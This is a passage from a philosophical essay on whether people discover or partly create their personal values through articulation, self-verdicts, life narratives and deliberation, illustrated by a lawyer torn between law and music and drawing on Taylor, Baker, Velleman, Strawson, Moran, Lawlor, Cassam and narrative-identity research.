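*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a problem that arises even in small choices. Someone at a café judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and at the same time judges that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. On Street's account, judgements that contradict each other so directly are not genuine judgements, so neither can give her a reason. If she has made no other judgement about the two dishes, she has no reason to order either. Yet both are filling, cheap and pleasant, and it seems plain that she has some reason to order each.

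Street's rule about depth does not help, because the woman holds both judgements equally weakly. She also judges that she ought to have lunch, but neither dish is a necessary means to that. Street could add that people have a reason to take any sufficient means to their ends. But then someone in a cold rehearsal room would have a reason to burn the cello for warmth, even if she judged that she had no reason to. The case is unusual, but Street holds that a theory of value must handle hypothetical cases.

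The lawyer's situation is more ordinary. She sees reasons to leave the law and reasons to stay but has not decided what she ought to do, so she probably has not made two conflicting judgments. According to *Constructivism about Reasons Part 3*, Street would have her look for a view about the trade-off that she already holds but has not stated, or ask which commitment is more fundamental to her life. Street is reluctant to accept that a dilemma is real because many apparent dilemmas come from ignorance, and the lawyer may not yet know what a musician's working week is like. But even after she finds out, music and the law may be about equally central to what she values. Her standpoint would then give her reasons for both lives without ranking them, and she would have nothing further to discover about which to choose.

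## Values partly made by putting them into words

Even if the lawyer's attitudes do not rank music and the law, she may be able to describe those attitudes better. Charles Taylor argues that describing attitudes can also change them. In *Self-Interpreting Animals*, an essay he collected in 1985, he defends the thesis, which he also finds in Heidegger and Gadamer, that human beings are self-interpreting animals. On this view, how people understand their feelings is part of what those feelings are.

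An emotion includes a sense of what Taylor calls an import, a way a situation matters to someone. A frightened person takes something to be dangerous, and an ashamed person takes something to be shameful. Danger is fairly easy to explain, because any animal with a body can be hurt. But nobody could explain what is shameful without mentioning beings who care about their own dignity, so Taylor calls imports of this kind subject-referring. If a man who is ashamed of his accent comes to think there is nothing low about it, he may still feel awkward when he speaks, but he is no longer ashamed. As *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* explains, Taylor thinks people cannot measure such imports and have to put them into words, which may change how they feel about themselves.

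### Weak and strong evaluation

The words people use to judge their own desires matter most here. In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor distinguishes two ways of judging them. In the first, weak evaluation, a person asks only which desire is stronger or how to satisfy as many as possible. A hungry swimmer, for example, might put off lunch so that she can both swim and eat. For her purposes, wanting something is enough to make it good, and she gives up a desire only when circumstances prevent her from satisfying both it and another she prefers.

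In strong evaluation, a person judges desires as higher or lower, worthy or unworthy. Someone tempted to run away may refuse because it would be cowardly, even if running away would not stop them from getting anything else they want. Courage conflicts with the urge to run whatever the circumstances, because being courageous partly consists in resisting such urges. The words for these judgments are also understood by contrast, so nobody can understand courage without understanding cowardice. Meijer compares strong evaluation with choosing ice cream. If someone who liked vanilla yesterday feels like strawberry today, they have no reason to stick to yesterday's preference. But if they suddenly stopped caring about people drowning, they could not dismiss the change by saying that they didn't feel like caring today.

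Strong evaluation extends beyond morality. The lawyer might think that a life with music is deeper than one without, or that staying at the firm for the money would be timid. If all she could do was weigh her desires, she could say that music attracted her more, but not what was better about it.

Taylor's main example is a man who struggles with overeating. At first he sees his habit as degrading and longs for the dignity of self-control. Then someone persuades him that the only things at stake are his cholesterol, his weight and his ability to climb stairs. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor thinks this desire is now a different kind of motivation, because it is no longer a desire for self-respect.

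### From guilt to resentment

Suppose the lawyer leaves the office at six on Thursdays for her quartet's rehearsal, and for some months has felt vaguely uneasy as she goes. The partner she works for looks up when she passes his door but does not speak. She decides that the feeling is guilt. Feeling guilty involves thinking you have done something wrong, so she begins to reproach herself in the lift and wants to make amends. She skips rehearsals and stays late without anyone asking her to. The unease gets worse, especially on the evenings she stays.

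A friend then reminds her that she has been doing two people's work for a year and that the partner has twice promised to hire someone. The lawyer already knew both facts, but she now begins to call her feeling resentment, which involves seeing herself as the person wronged. The evenings she gave up now seem like something the partner took from her. She no longer wants to apologise, and plans to ask for her Thursdays back. Her view of music has also changed. While she felt guilty, she saw rehearsing as an indulgence that burdened her colleagues, but she can hardly resent losing it unless she thinks it deserves her time.

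A sceptic could say that this is nothing unusual, since feelings often change when beliefs do. A hiker, for example, stops fearing a dog after noticing its chain. Taylor can reply that guilt is not just an effect of thinking that one has done wrong. If the lawyer stopped seeing herself as having wronged anyone, any remaining discomfort would not be guilt. A change in how she understands her situation is therefore itself a change in the feeling.

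This is convincing for guilt and resentment, but it doesn't show that the change requires words. Abbey, in *Timely Meditations in an Untimely Mode*, points out that interpretations can be tacit, and the lawyer might have resented the partner for months before she said so. The case that values are partly made is strongest if she felt no resentment until then. Her unease would then have fit either understanding of her situation, and naming it would have made it definite and given her something definite to want.

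### What a description can be faithful to

Taylor contrasts simple descriptions, such as calling a table brown, which don't change the thing described, with articulations, which try to formulate something vague or confused and change it in the process. This is puzzling, because if the lawyer's feeling becomes guilt when she calls it guilt, and would have become resentment if she had called it that, either name would seem to be correct, and she could not have made a mistake.

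Taylor answers that an articulation must be faithful to "a largely inarticulated sense of what is of decisive importance". Some articulations are more truthful than others, and because a bad one also shapes what it misdescribes, people speak of distortion and delusion as well as error. When the lawyer wrongly called her unease guilt, it turned into self-reproach, and she lost sight of her grievance.

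She still has to tell a good articulation from a bad one. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor says that a successful interpretation clarifies a meaning that was present in a confused form, so that what was puzzling makes sense. Resentment is a better interpretation than guilt because it explains why she felt worse on the evenings when she stayed. Abbey compares the search to looking for the right word. Several words might convey the same information, but one expresses the experience better, and someone may later find an even better one.

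Taylor recognises that the test has limits. He asks what happens if someone does not see that an interpretation makes sense, and he denies that people have a neutral language for comparing rival interpretations of themselves. The man who overeats could explain his old talk of degradation as a childish fear of losing his parents' love. A friend could explain his new talk of cholesterol as a failure of nerve. Each interpretation makes sense of the evidence and explains why someone might wrongly accept the other. The man can only look again at his life and be ready to revise even his most basic terms, which Taylor says is very difficult and may take discipline and time.

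Critics can object that this answer returns to a detection view. If the lawyer's inarticulate sense of what matters is the standard for her words, it seems her value was already there and the words only reported it. Taylor's later writing strengthens the objection. Meijer quotes his 1989 definition of strong evaluation, under which the standards for judging desires "stand independent of" people's desires, inclinations and choices.

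The definition, however, concerns what makes a standard valid, not how a person comes to care about particular things. Taylor could hold that the worth of music does not depend on the lawyer and also that how she describes her own concern for music partly shapes it. The objection about her inarticulate sense is harder to answer. It succeeds if that sense is already complete and only hidden from her, but a vague sense may rule out some descriptions without selecting one. The lawyer's unease may rule out guilt but leave open whether she resents the partner or is disappointed in him. If so, her choice of words would help settle what she feels, though she would still be wrong to call it guilt.

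### Patterns that constitute and respond

Taylor does not explain in much detail how a concern can be both a standard for feelings and partly made by them. Helm (2001) gives a more exact account in *Emotional Reason*, based on the patterns of emotion and desire that he thinks make up caring. According to Helm, people seem both to invent their personal values and to discover them by deliberating. These seem incompatible if either the value or the feelings must come first. If music mattered to the lawyer before she had any feelings about it, her feelings could only register that fact, but if her feelings made it matter, they would have nothing to register. Helm denies that either has to come first.

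The meaning of a word depends on how people use it, yet any one person can use it wrongly, because the rest of the usage sets a standard. On Helm's account, emotions are related to what matters in a similar way. If music matters to the lawyer, her whole pattern of feelings about it makes it important to her, and each hope or worry responds to that importance. If she felt nothing when the quartet broke up, that would be a failure by the standard her other feelings set, unless enough of them had also faded.

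She can use this to test whether "resentment" is the right word. If she really thinks music has a claim on her evenings, she should be relieved when the partner finally hires someone, and grateful to colleagues who protect her Thursdays. If she gets her evenings back and just feels flat, she probably misunderstood what was bothering her. Perhaps she wanted the partner to respect her and did not much care about the rehearsals.

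Her judgement can also influence the pattern. According to Metapsychology's review of *Emotional Reason*, Helm holds that explicit evaluations put pressure on people's desires to conform to them. When someone's outlook is badly divided, this pressure is normally not enough, and the person has to change their felt evaluations slowly until those evaluations form one perspective again. Deliberation is partly discovery, because people come to understand better how the things that matter to them fit together, and partly invention, because what they arrive at need not have existed in that form before.

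Coherence alone often allows more than one resolution. The lawyer could bring her feelings into line by coming to care either more or less about music. In *Emotions and Motivation*, Helm observes that people who can list the reasons on each side, but cannot say why one side outweighs the other, may choose the option that "feels" right. This makes sense if her feelings favour one option, but they may not. A coherent pattern can also form around something worthless. The man from the closed sect has hopes, fears and reliefs that fit together well, so Helm's account implies that the sect matters to him, but not that it deserves to.

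### A verdict on what one wants

Derek Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, argues that people's psychology very often leaves open what they want most, and that their own judgement can then settle it. He describes standing in a record shop with a CD in his hand, wondering whether he wants it more than his fifteen dollars. He treats this as a question about his own mind, not about which is worth more, because people can care more about one thing than another without thinking it more valuable. For example, Baker cares more about philosophy than about physics or sculpture, but does not consider it more worthwhile.

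A desire seems stronger when it motivates a person more and comes with more intense feelings, but some desires motivate strongly with little feeling, and others do the reverse. Baker imagines a woman who would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. Another cup of coffee would give her only a little satisfaction, yet she goes out in the rain to get one. It is unclear which she wants more. The answer cannot depend on feeling alone, because someone who would be just as happy with a clean office and also set about cleaning it would want it more than she does. Motivation therefore matters too, but there seems to be no common scale for adding it to feeling.

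Each of these is also hard to measure by itself. Advertisements can strengthen a motive for a few minutes. Feelings vary with mood and come in different kinds. A runner can tell that their pride in finishing a first marathon is more intense than their pleasure in a mediocre sitcom, but it is hard to know what it would mean to be exactly as proud of one thing as pleased by another. If valuing something makes a person want it more, that increase is another quantity to include.

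Some of these examples may show only that people find it hard to compare their desires, not that there is nothing to find out. The office example is stronger, because someone who knew everything about the woman's feelings and motives would still need a rule for combining them. Baker expects this indeterminacy to affect especially large questions, such as which career to pursue or whether to have children. He thinks it would be strange if "What do I want?" had no answer in the cases where people are most inclined to ask it. This argument is weak, since people might well ask a question that has no answer, but he also explains how they could create an answer.

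His model comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose a law bans vehicles from a park and leaves it unclear whether skateboards count. A judge rules that they do. The police enforce the ruling, lawyers advise their clients accordingly, and other judges cite it. For Hart, the law consists of social facts of this kind, so the ruling helps to make itself true, even if the judge meant only to report what the law already was. Baker calls such a judgement verdictive, a term he takes from J. L. Austin, and thinks that beliefs about one's own desires can work in the same way:

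1. The lawyer's feelings and past conduct do not settle whether she wants music or the law more, but to her they seem to favour music.
2. She concludes that she wants music more, and takes herself to have found this out.
3. Her belief implies that some plans now make more sense for her than others. Because she is fairly rational, she tends to adopt them. She turns down a promotion, for instance, and makes herself practise when she is tired.
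4. Wanting music more partly consists in being disposed to choose it over the law. She now has that disposition, so her belief is true, and it is true partly because she holds it.

This account explains why settling what one wants can feel like finding out. Other philosophers hold that people settle such questions by a commitment or an act of will. Baker accepts that people may have these powers, but thinks they usually experience their desires passively, as when someone realises that they have fallen in love. People do not form beliefs at will either, so the lawyer can shape her desires through her beliefs about them without feeling that she has chosen them. Baker's explanation also assumes less than David Velleman's, in which such beliefs come true because people are driven to understand themselves and so act as they predict they will. In Baker's, the lawyer can believe that she wants music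 most and still predict that she will give in and stay on the sofa tonight.

### When a self-description fails

A verdict can settle only what the facts leave open. If the lawyer's motives and feelings already clearly favour the law, her belief that she wants music more is false when she forms it. A verdict also doesn't change what music is worth.

Even where the facts allow more than one answer about what the lawyer values, her verdict may fail to shape her attitudes. A judge can rely on police and other courts to enforce a ruling, but the lawyer has only her own tendency to bring her attitudes into line with her beliefs, and nobody does this perfectly. If she skips one practice because she is tired, she may just be weak-willed, since what counts is how she is disposed to act across many situations. But if she accepts client dinners month after month and is pleased whenever the quartet cancels,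 the verdict has failed. She may notice the problem earlier, because people sometimes feel resistance to a description of themselves that they are trying out, as Krista Lawlor points out.

Baker also allows that a verdict may change what a person pursues without changing their feelings. This matters more for values than for wants, because valuing something includes being open to emotion about it. If the lawyer rearranged her week around the cello but felt nothing when she played, she would be in much the same position as Martin, the executive who resolved to care about his family. Her verdict might have settled what she wanted most, at least as far as her choices went, but music would not yet be one of her values in the full sense.

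Self-deception is hard to tell apart from this kind of self-making, because in both a person believes something about themselves that the evidence did not establish, and the belief then affects how they live. The difference seems to lie in what the evidence showed and how the person treats it. Suppose the man in the sect calls each of his doubts a temptation. He begins to feel them as temptations, and the label gives him a reason to ignore them. His description lasts only because he avoids evidence that would overturn it. If the lawyer's evidence really was balanced, she can review it as often as she likes without having to give up her verdict.

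Baker's account makes this contrast less clear. Rae Langton, criticising Velleman, asked how anyone could reasonably form a belief that would come true only if they formed it. Suppose God told someone that it would rain tomorrow if they believed it would, and not otherwise. They would have no evidence for believing that it would rain or that it wouldn't. Similarly, if the lawyer accepted Baker's theory and knew that her desires were indeterminate, she would have no good evidence that she wanted music more. Baker replies that people can believe irrationally, for example by ignoring the evidence of indeterminacy, just as someone terrified of germs may keep calm by deceiving themselves about how common germs are. On this reply, a well-informed person would need a little self-deception to make up their mind.

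The lawyer may not need to hide anything from herself. Baker notes that a judge may recognise that the law is unclear and knowingly make a new rule. The lawyer could likewise admit that nothing yet settles whether she wants music more, and put music first anyway. That would be a decision and would probably feel like one, so it would not explain the ordinary experience of finding out what one wants.

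Some false descriptions of what a person values become true. Baker thinks a mistaken verdict can guide a person's plans, imagination and talk for long enough that their desires shift to match it. A lawyer who dreaded every Monday might tell herself for ten years that she loved the law, and by the end she might love it. If she had to ignore her dread to believe this at the start, she was deceiving herself then, even though the belief later came true.

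## Values formed by telling one's life story

When the lawyer works out that she resents giving up her Thursdays, she has described one feeling. If she then explains how she became a lawyer with a cello in the spare room, she is telling a story. Telling a story means putting events in order, connecting causes with effects and treating some events as turning points. A story also has a direction, so some next steps seem to continue it and others seem to break it off.

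A lawyer deciding whether to leave her firm for music could tell at least two stories about the same forty years. In one, she loved the cello as a child, went to law school because her parents worried about money, and has been gradually returning to music ever since. Leaving the firm would complete this story. In the other, years of practice taught her the patience that made her a good lawyer, and music is how she rests from work she is proud of. Leaving would then be hard to understand. The stories differ on why she went to law school, which is partly a question of fact. They also differ on which events matter most, and the facts alone may not settle that.

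Elisabeth Camp, in *Stories and Selves*, argues that stories help people grasp a sequence of past events as a whole and give them templates for action. But she points out that an event in a story gets its meaning from what it contributes to the ending. This is a problem for people in the middle of their lives, who have to act before they know the ending. If the lawyer leaves and fails as a musician, law school may later look like the good decision she threw away.

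### The unity of a life

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre also describes the unity of a human life as the unity of a quest. For him, to ask what is good for me is to ask how best to live out that unity and bring it to completion. The quest is for the good life, and a good life is one spent seeking it. In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson (2004) quotes the central passages to reject them.

On this view, the lawyer would come to understand what she is looking for by pursuing it, rather than by finding her values in her present feelings or inventing them. But she could pursue the good in a concert hall or in a law firm, so the idea of a quest does little to help her choose between them.

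MacIntyre's unity seems to belong to the life itself, and a biographer might see it when the person does not. Marya Schechtman is more concerned with how people understand their own lives. In netn.fi's interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she explains that people become moral selves, who can take responsibility for what they have done, by keeping track of the continuing story of their lives. They do this mostly without putting it into words. When Schechtman answers the interviewer's questions, her existing understanding of herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career affects what the task means to her. Similarly, a beginner and the lawyer might play the same scale, but the lawyer plays it as someone who has kept up the cello since childhood.

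Schechtman insists that a life story must fit the basic facts, such as where someone was born, what they do for a living and whether they have children. People may misremember some events and disagree with others about what an event meant. But they cannot become whoever they imagine themselves to be, and other people cannot make a story about them true by telling it. She calls the element of construction in her view "a very small one". Under her constraint, the lawyer could not say that she turned down a place at a conservatoire if nobody offered her one. The constraint would rule out neither of the lawyer's two stories if both fit the record, and telling one of them could then help to form a value. By treating law school as a detour, the lawyer gives music a central place in her life that it would not have from the dates alone.

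### Acting so as to fit the story

In *The Self as Narrator*, an essay in *Self to Self*, David Velleman (2020) describes how a story could also change what happens next. He is responding to Daniel Dennett, who thinks the self is a fictional character in an autobiography that the brain composes. Dennett imagines a robot that narrates the adventures of "Gilbert". If someone locks the robot in a closet, the story soon has Gilbert locked in a closet. Velleman adds that the robot could announce that it was going into the closet, and then go in because it had said so.

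He thinks people do this constantly. Someone who is pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and leaves because they said it. In his view, people want their conduct to match what they have told themselves about it, so announcing an action slightly strengthens their motive to do it. The character in the autobiography is therefore invented, but is also a real person, because the inventor acts the part while making it up.

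Saying that she is off to rehearsal can decide whether the lawyer goes when her motives are fairly evenly balanced, much as Baker's verdicts can settle only what a person's desires leave open. If she has strong reasons to stay at her desk, saying it may have no effect, and if she was already going, she has only reported the fact. Her motives also limit which stories make sense. Velleman holds that people have reason to do what would continue their story coherently, so it would be circular for him to explain coherence in terms of reasons. He appeals to causes instead, and counts an action as fitting the story if the person's existing desires and beliefs would explain it well. The lawyer therefore cannot make just any ending coherent by preferring it.

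Velleman cites experiments in support. In one, people who predicted that they would vote did so at a higher rate than average, and he infers that some voted because they had predicted it. In another, people behaved less shyly in unfamiliar company when researchers led them to attribute their anxiety to something other than shyness. Velleman also cites the psychologist Prescott Lecky's example of a bright student who kept misspelling words despite years of tutoring. Lecky thought the student had accepted the idea that he was a poor speller and was acting consistently with it. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, but he would like to believe that a wish for consistency is one cause of such behaviour.

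These examples concern what people do, not what they care about. Velleman himself thinks people tell many small, disconnected stories, some only about eating a meal or answering the phone. The lawyer's announcement on Thursday may get her to one rehearsal without making music more important to her. Like Lecky's student, she may also act to stay in character. If she has told herself since law school that she is not a person who takes risks, she may turn down a year's unpaid leave even though she does not value caution.

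### What psychologists measure

The psychologist Dan McAdams studies narrative identity, a person's inner life story, which links their past, their present and the future they expect. According to *The Episodic Man*, this story emerges in adolescence and early adulthood, as people learn to draw conclusions about themselves from particular memories. They tell stories to other people, watch how the listeners react and change the stories in response. If the lawyer's friends always enjoy hearing how she fell asleep in a lecture on contracts, she may tell the story more often and come to think that the law never suited her.

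Researchers collect life stories and train coders to score their themes. Agency is the narrator's sense that they can affect the course of their life, and communion covers love, friendship, care and belonging. *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples*, for example, scores both from −2 to 2. Another theme is redemption, in which something bad turns into something good. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* describes redemption as a cultural template for telling hard experiences in the United States, where most of this research comes from. A redemptive story may therefore reflect what American listeners like to hear as well as what the teller cares about.

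These scores reflect how people tell their stories more than what they value. The lawyer could describe either giving up music or returning to it as a bold decision, and both stories would score highly for agency. Communion scores come closer to measuring a value, since people who care about friendship probably mention it more.

The themes of people's life stories are fairly stable. Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, studied the life stories of 172 people aged 8 to 77 at four points over twelve years. People whose stories contained more fulfilled agency or communion than others' tended to still rank higher four and eight years later, though this tendency was only moderate. People evidently do not invent a new self each time they tell their story. This stability could come from lasting values or from temperament.

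Much of the research asks whether these themes predict well-being. *The Incremental Validity of Narrative Identity in Predicting Well-Being* (2016), a review by Adler and colleagues, concludes that they do, beyond what other differences between people and their situations predict. This held whether researchers measured well-being at the same time as the story or later. But happy people may simply tell happier stories. In a study of 235 people who wrote their life stories, researchers controlled for how positive the stories were and how people generally experienced their memories, and found that agency then predicted only one measure of well-being and communion predicted none. A defender could answer that a positive tone is part of how a story helps, so controlling for it removes some of the real effect. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that agency and communion contribute much on their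 own.

A story that predicts later well-being may not cause it, because recovering from an illness, for example, could change both someone's story and their mood. Studies with many repeated measurements can at least trace the order of changes. Lind, Ture and colleagues, in *Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being*, followed 157 adults in late midlife for nine years and collected 1,211 accounts of their greatest challenges. But the accompanying yearly questionnaires measured well-being and depression, not values. *Adolescents’ Identity Formation* comes closer because it relates agency to the commitments that young people form and explore, and a commitment to a career is more like a value than a good mood is. But if young people with agentic stories also have firmer commitments, the commitments may have shaped the stories.

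### Retelling a life as a hero's journey

Experiments are better evidence that a story has effects. Rogers, Chicas and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero’s Journey Increases Meaning in Life*, used a plot that the mythologist Joseph Campbell found in stories from many cultures. In this plot, a protagonist leaves familiar surroundings on a quest, meets allies and challenges, and returns changed, with something to give the community. Participants answered a question about each element in their own lives and then described how they might be "a hero on an epic journey". A control group wrote about neutral topics, such as objects in their homes.

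In one experiment, 240 people wrote their life stories two days before the exercise and again straight after it. Coders rated the later stories as slightly more like a hero's journey in the group that had done the exercise (3.18) than in the control group (2.98). In another experiment, with 381 people, those who did the exercise rated their lives as more meaningful (5.14) than those who did not (4.83). This difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it did not depend on how meaningful people had found their lives the day before.

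A further experiment with 449 people tried to separate the story from its ingredients:

| What participants wrote | Average rating of meaning in life |
|---|---|
| The full hero's journey | 5.73 |
| Separate episodes of themselves as an "epic hero" | 5.49 |
| The same elements in random order, with no hero | 5.46 |
| Neutral descriptions | 5.20 |

Rogers and colleagues conclude that the elements and the heroic frame both contribute, and that life feels meaningful because the two are joined into one story. The results support the first claim better than the second. The full story did not do significantly better than either partial version, and people who wrote disconnected heroic episodes had no plot. Thinking well of oneself and remembering important events might explain most of the effect.

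The team also tested whether the exercise helped people find meaning that was actually there. They showed 275 people 30 strings of letters, half of which followed a hidden pattern. People who had done the exercise picked out more strings, 12.33 on average against 11.07, but were no more accurate. Letter strings are very different from a person's memories, but if life stories work the same way, the lawyer might finish the exercise seeing more signs that music was always her calling, whether or not it was. Rogers and colleagues reply that events in real life seldom have a "true" meaning. Anyone with a detection view of values would dispute that, and the experiment cannot settle it.

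In the last experiment, 267 people described a personal problem and returned to it the next day. Those who did the exercise said they were coping more resiliently, but coders who read their plans for the following month found no reliable difference. The exercise seems to have changed how people described themselves more than what they intended to do.

All the participants were American, and Rogers and colleagues do not know how long the effects last. The exercise begins by asking people about their identity, personality and core values, but the researchers mainly measured people's sense of meaning, well-being and coping. A lawyer could find her life more meaningful after the exercise while still caring about the same things. To learn whether retelling forms values, researchers would need to measure what people care about before the exercise and again some months later. They could also have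 some people tell their lives as a return to an early love and others as the growth of a career, and see whether the two groups' priorities came to differ.

### Living without a story

Strawson denies that everyone experiences life as a story, and also that people need to do so to live well. He calls people Episodic if they have little sense that the self they are now was there in the more distant past or will be there in the future. He counts himself among them. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up, and he knows it happened to the same human being, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now.

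Episodic people can still have deep attachments. Strawson's example is Montaigne, who complained of a terrible memory but thought himself better at friendship than at anything else. Strawson also observes that a musician's playing can embody years of practice even if the musician doesn't remember practicing. This is a strong point against the idea that values need a life story. The lawyer's brother can be devoted to his garden without seeing it as the outcome of anything.

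Strawson also argues that telling one's story distorts it. He cites research on memory to argue that every conscious recall alters the memory, so the people who retell their lives most end up furthest from the truth. This conclusion goes too far, because an alteration can also be a correction, as when the lawyer finds an old diary and learns that she applied to law school against her parents' advice. Strawson accepts that a person can find a story in their life without falsifying it, and that some people's memories are basically accurate.

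In the netn.fi interview, Schechtman answers such objections, though she does not mention Strawson. She says that a life story need not resemble a novel or have a single theme, and that selecting what to emphasise is different from denying facts. The story is mostly implicit, so Strawson might have one in her sense, since he knows his own history and accepts that it has a special relevance to him. He could reply that this makes the claim close to trivial, like calling making coffee a narrative because it has steps. Schechtman is claiming more than that, because her view concerns how a person's whole history affects their present experience. But people can keep track of their history without working out from it what matters to them. She leaves open whether seeing one's life as a unified whole adds any moral depth.

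Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson's thesis is not a valid alternative to the narrative account of identity. That may be right about identity, but to make his case about personal values, Strawson needs only a few examples of people who care deeply about things without telling themselves a life story. Montaigne seems to be one. If the lawyer is like Montaigne, she may learn more about what music means to her from the next rehearsal than from recounting the last thirty years. If she does think in stories, she can test hers by asking her parents what they actually said about law school.

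## Whether people know their values by looking or by deciding

Friends who have watched the lawyer for twenty years might know better than she does how much music matters to her. They have seen her turn down dinners to rehearse, and they remember how she talked when the quartet nearly broke up. She could study the same evidence and add her own memories and feelings to it. But she usually finds out what she thinks about a question by considering the question rather than studying herself. When a colleague asks whether she thinks a client deserves to win, for example, she considers the client's case, and the conclusion she reaches is what she thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether asking what one values is more like studying oneself or judging the case.

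### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people ordinarily know their attitudes by making up their minds. He begins with belief. If a friend asks a man whether he thinks there will be another world war, the man thinks about armies and alliances. He answers this question about his own mind by weighing the same reasons he would weigh if asked whether there will be a war, and Moran calls this transparency.

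Other attitudes can work in the same way. *Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor, 2009) illustrates Moran's view with a person who wonders whether she fears being unemployed. She asks herself whether unemployment is something to fear, decides that it is, and so fears it. Similarly, the lawyer would ask whether music is worth the evenings and the lost salary, not what she feels when she picks up the bow. Moran points out that someone who says "I don't know what I want" may have a definite desire that she cannot identify, or she may not have formed one yet, in which case there is nothing for her to find.

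Someone who knows her attitude in this way can avow it, which means endorsing it as well as reporting it. If she avows resentment, she commits herself to the view that somebody has wronged her, whereas merely attributing resentment to herself commits her to a fact about her psychology, as if she were describing a stranger. Moran's example is a patient whose therapist tells her that she feels betrayed by someone. The evidence convinces her that she does, but when she thinks about the person, she cannot see that he betrayed her. In a passage that Lawlor quotes, Moran says that the truth she has learned "may as well be about some other person".

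More evidence would not help the patient. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer retells Moran's thought experiment about someone who sees her own mind completely and without error. This person might still have no influence over what she saw, and would then be like a telepath reading someone else's thoughts.

Moran also describes a man who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job. The coin lands heads, which means taking it, and he considers tossing again to make sure. He could learn nothing from a second toss, because the first bound him only as long as he let it. He may say that he learned from the toss what he had wanted all along. Moran replies that if the man discovered anything, it was by vividly imagining the job and noticing what made him uncomfortable about it. But that discomfort could be evidence of something he already cared about, so the example also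 gives some support to a detection view.

Moran makes a strong case that people do more than observe what they value, but he supports the creation and partly-made views only in part. In his account, a person who deliberates shapes her own attitude, not the worth of its object. She asks what is worth wanting, so she relies on reasons, whereas Sartre's radical choice is supposed to come before all reasons. Moran also qualifies Taylor's claim that interpreting a feeling helps make it what it is. If the lawyer decides that her guilt was baseless, relief may replace it, but what she felt before was still guilt. The new description changes her feelings only because she believes it. Some of her attitudes may not respond to her reasons, and she has to learn about those from evidence.

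### Katherine's question

Lawlor thinks that people often learn what they want from evidence, even when nothing is wrong with them. In her main example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She cannot tell whether they are an instruction, a question or the answer to something she has been considering for months.

As Katherine puts away clothes that her son has outgrown, she notices herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says that she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She asks herself what is causing these images and feelings. A desire for another child would explain them, so she tells herself, "I think I want another," and waits to see whether that still seems right. If she thinks, "No, that's not it," she returns to what she imagined, perhaps replaying it deliberately.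 She might then notice that the child she imagines is always just like the son she already has, and may conclude that she really wants to have him all over again.

According to Lawlor, a correct answer usually has two effects. It explains why Katherine's mind has been so full of these images, and it changes the images that follow. She begins to feel hope or anticipation, and she asks how they might manage having a child instead of whether she wants one. Neither effect proves the answer correct, because some people find uncertainty so unpleasant that they cling to the first answer they reach, and others keep suspecting a more complicated desire behind it.

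The change in Katherine's feelings is weaker evidence for detection than Lawlor suggests. If Baker is right that a belief about one's desires can help make itself true, accepting the answer could have produced Katherine's hope and planning, whether or not she wanted a child before. Her resistance to a wrong answer is better evidence, because she was ready to believe that she wanted a second child, but something in what she imagined counted against it.

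Lawlor accuses Moran of conflating the question of what one wants with the question of what to want. Katherine could decide that another child would be a mistake and still want one. She could also set aside money and her relatives' expectations, and ask whether she wants another child regardless. The objection is convincing for desires, but values are harder to separate from reasons, because valuing something includes seeing reasons for it. If Katherine saw no reason to have another child, she could still long for one, but it would be less clear that she valued having one.

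### Evidence about values

Quassim Cassam applies the observational view to values. In "Knowing Yourself", a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), he distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, emotions and values. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, and people can fail to get it. They may resist it because it threatens their picture of themselves.

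Cassam's example is the British politician Tony Benn, who asked in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" Cassam thinks Benn needed to know what he cared about and how he tended to explain political events, as well as whether he accepted a list of propositions. Benn might not have been able to tell from his conduct alone. Friedrich Engels, for example, drank heavily and lived well, but few people would conclude that he wasn't a socialist. Cassam says Benn would have had to interpret patterns in his own thoughts and desires.

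An example that Cassam takes from Taylor poses a more serious problem for transparency. A man says that race should make no difference, but he feels moral solidarity only with members of his own race. If he asks himself whether people of all races matter equally, he will answer yes and may conclude that he values racial equality. But his feelings suggest that he values it much less than he thinks. Moran can rightly say that the man is failing to bring his feelings into line with his judgement. Still, if the man wants to know what he values, he should not rely on his judgement alone.

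Cassam also discusses Marcel, the narrator of Proust's *Remembrance of Things Past*, who has analysed his feelings and decided that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has left, and in his anguish he realises that he was wrong. Martha Nussbaum argues that the anguish constitutes his love rather than merely indicating it, so that while he was denying his love he was not loving her. Cassam replies that the anguish is evidence that Marcel has to interpret, because people also suffer when they lose someone they depend on but do not love. Cassam's reading seems better, because Marcel could misread his anguish, just as the lawyer could misread her reluctance to hand over her cello.

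Cassam's view allows deliberation to change what it reveals. Someone who believes she did wrong may infer from that belief that she feels remorse. If she then decides that she did nothing wrong, the remorse may fade, much as the lawyer's guilt did. Her thoughts about the act are her evidence of what she feels, and they also change the feeling. So the same episode can fit both an observational account of self-knowledge and Taylor's view that we partly make our feelings.

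Cassam also objects that Moran's method often replaces an easy question with a hard one, as Carruthers (2015) explains in a review of the book. Someone at a bar may know at once that she wants a vodka martini but have no idea whether she ought to want one. This is a strong objection to Moran's method as a general account of how people know what they want, but a weaker one for values, where neither question is easy. The lawyer can't quickly say whether she values music more than the law, and thinking about what each is worth may be as good a way to begin as any.

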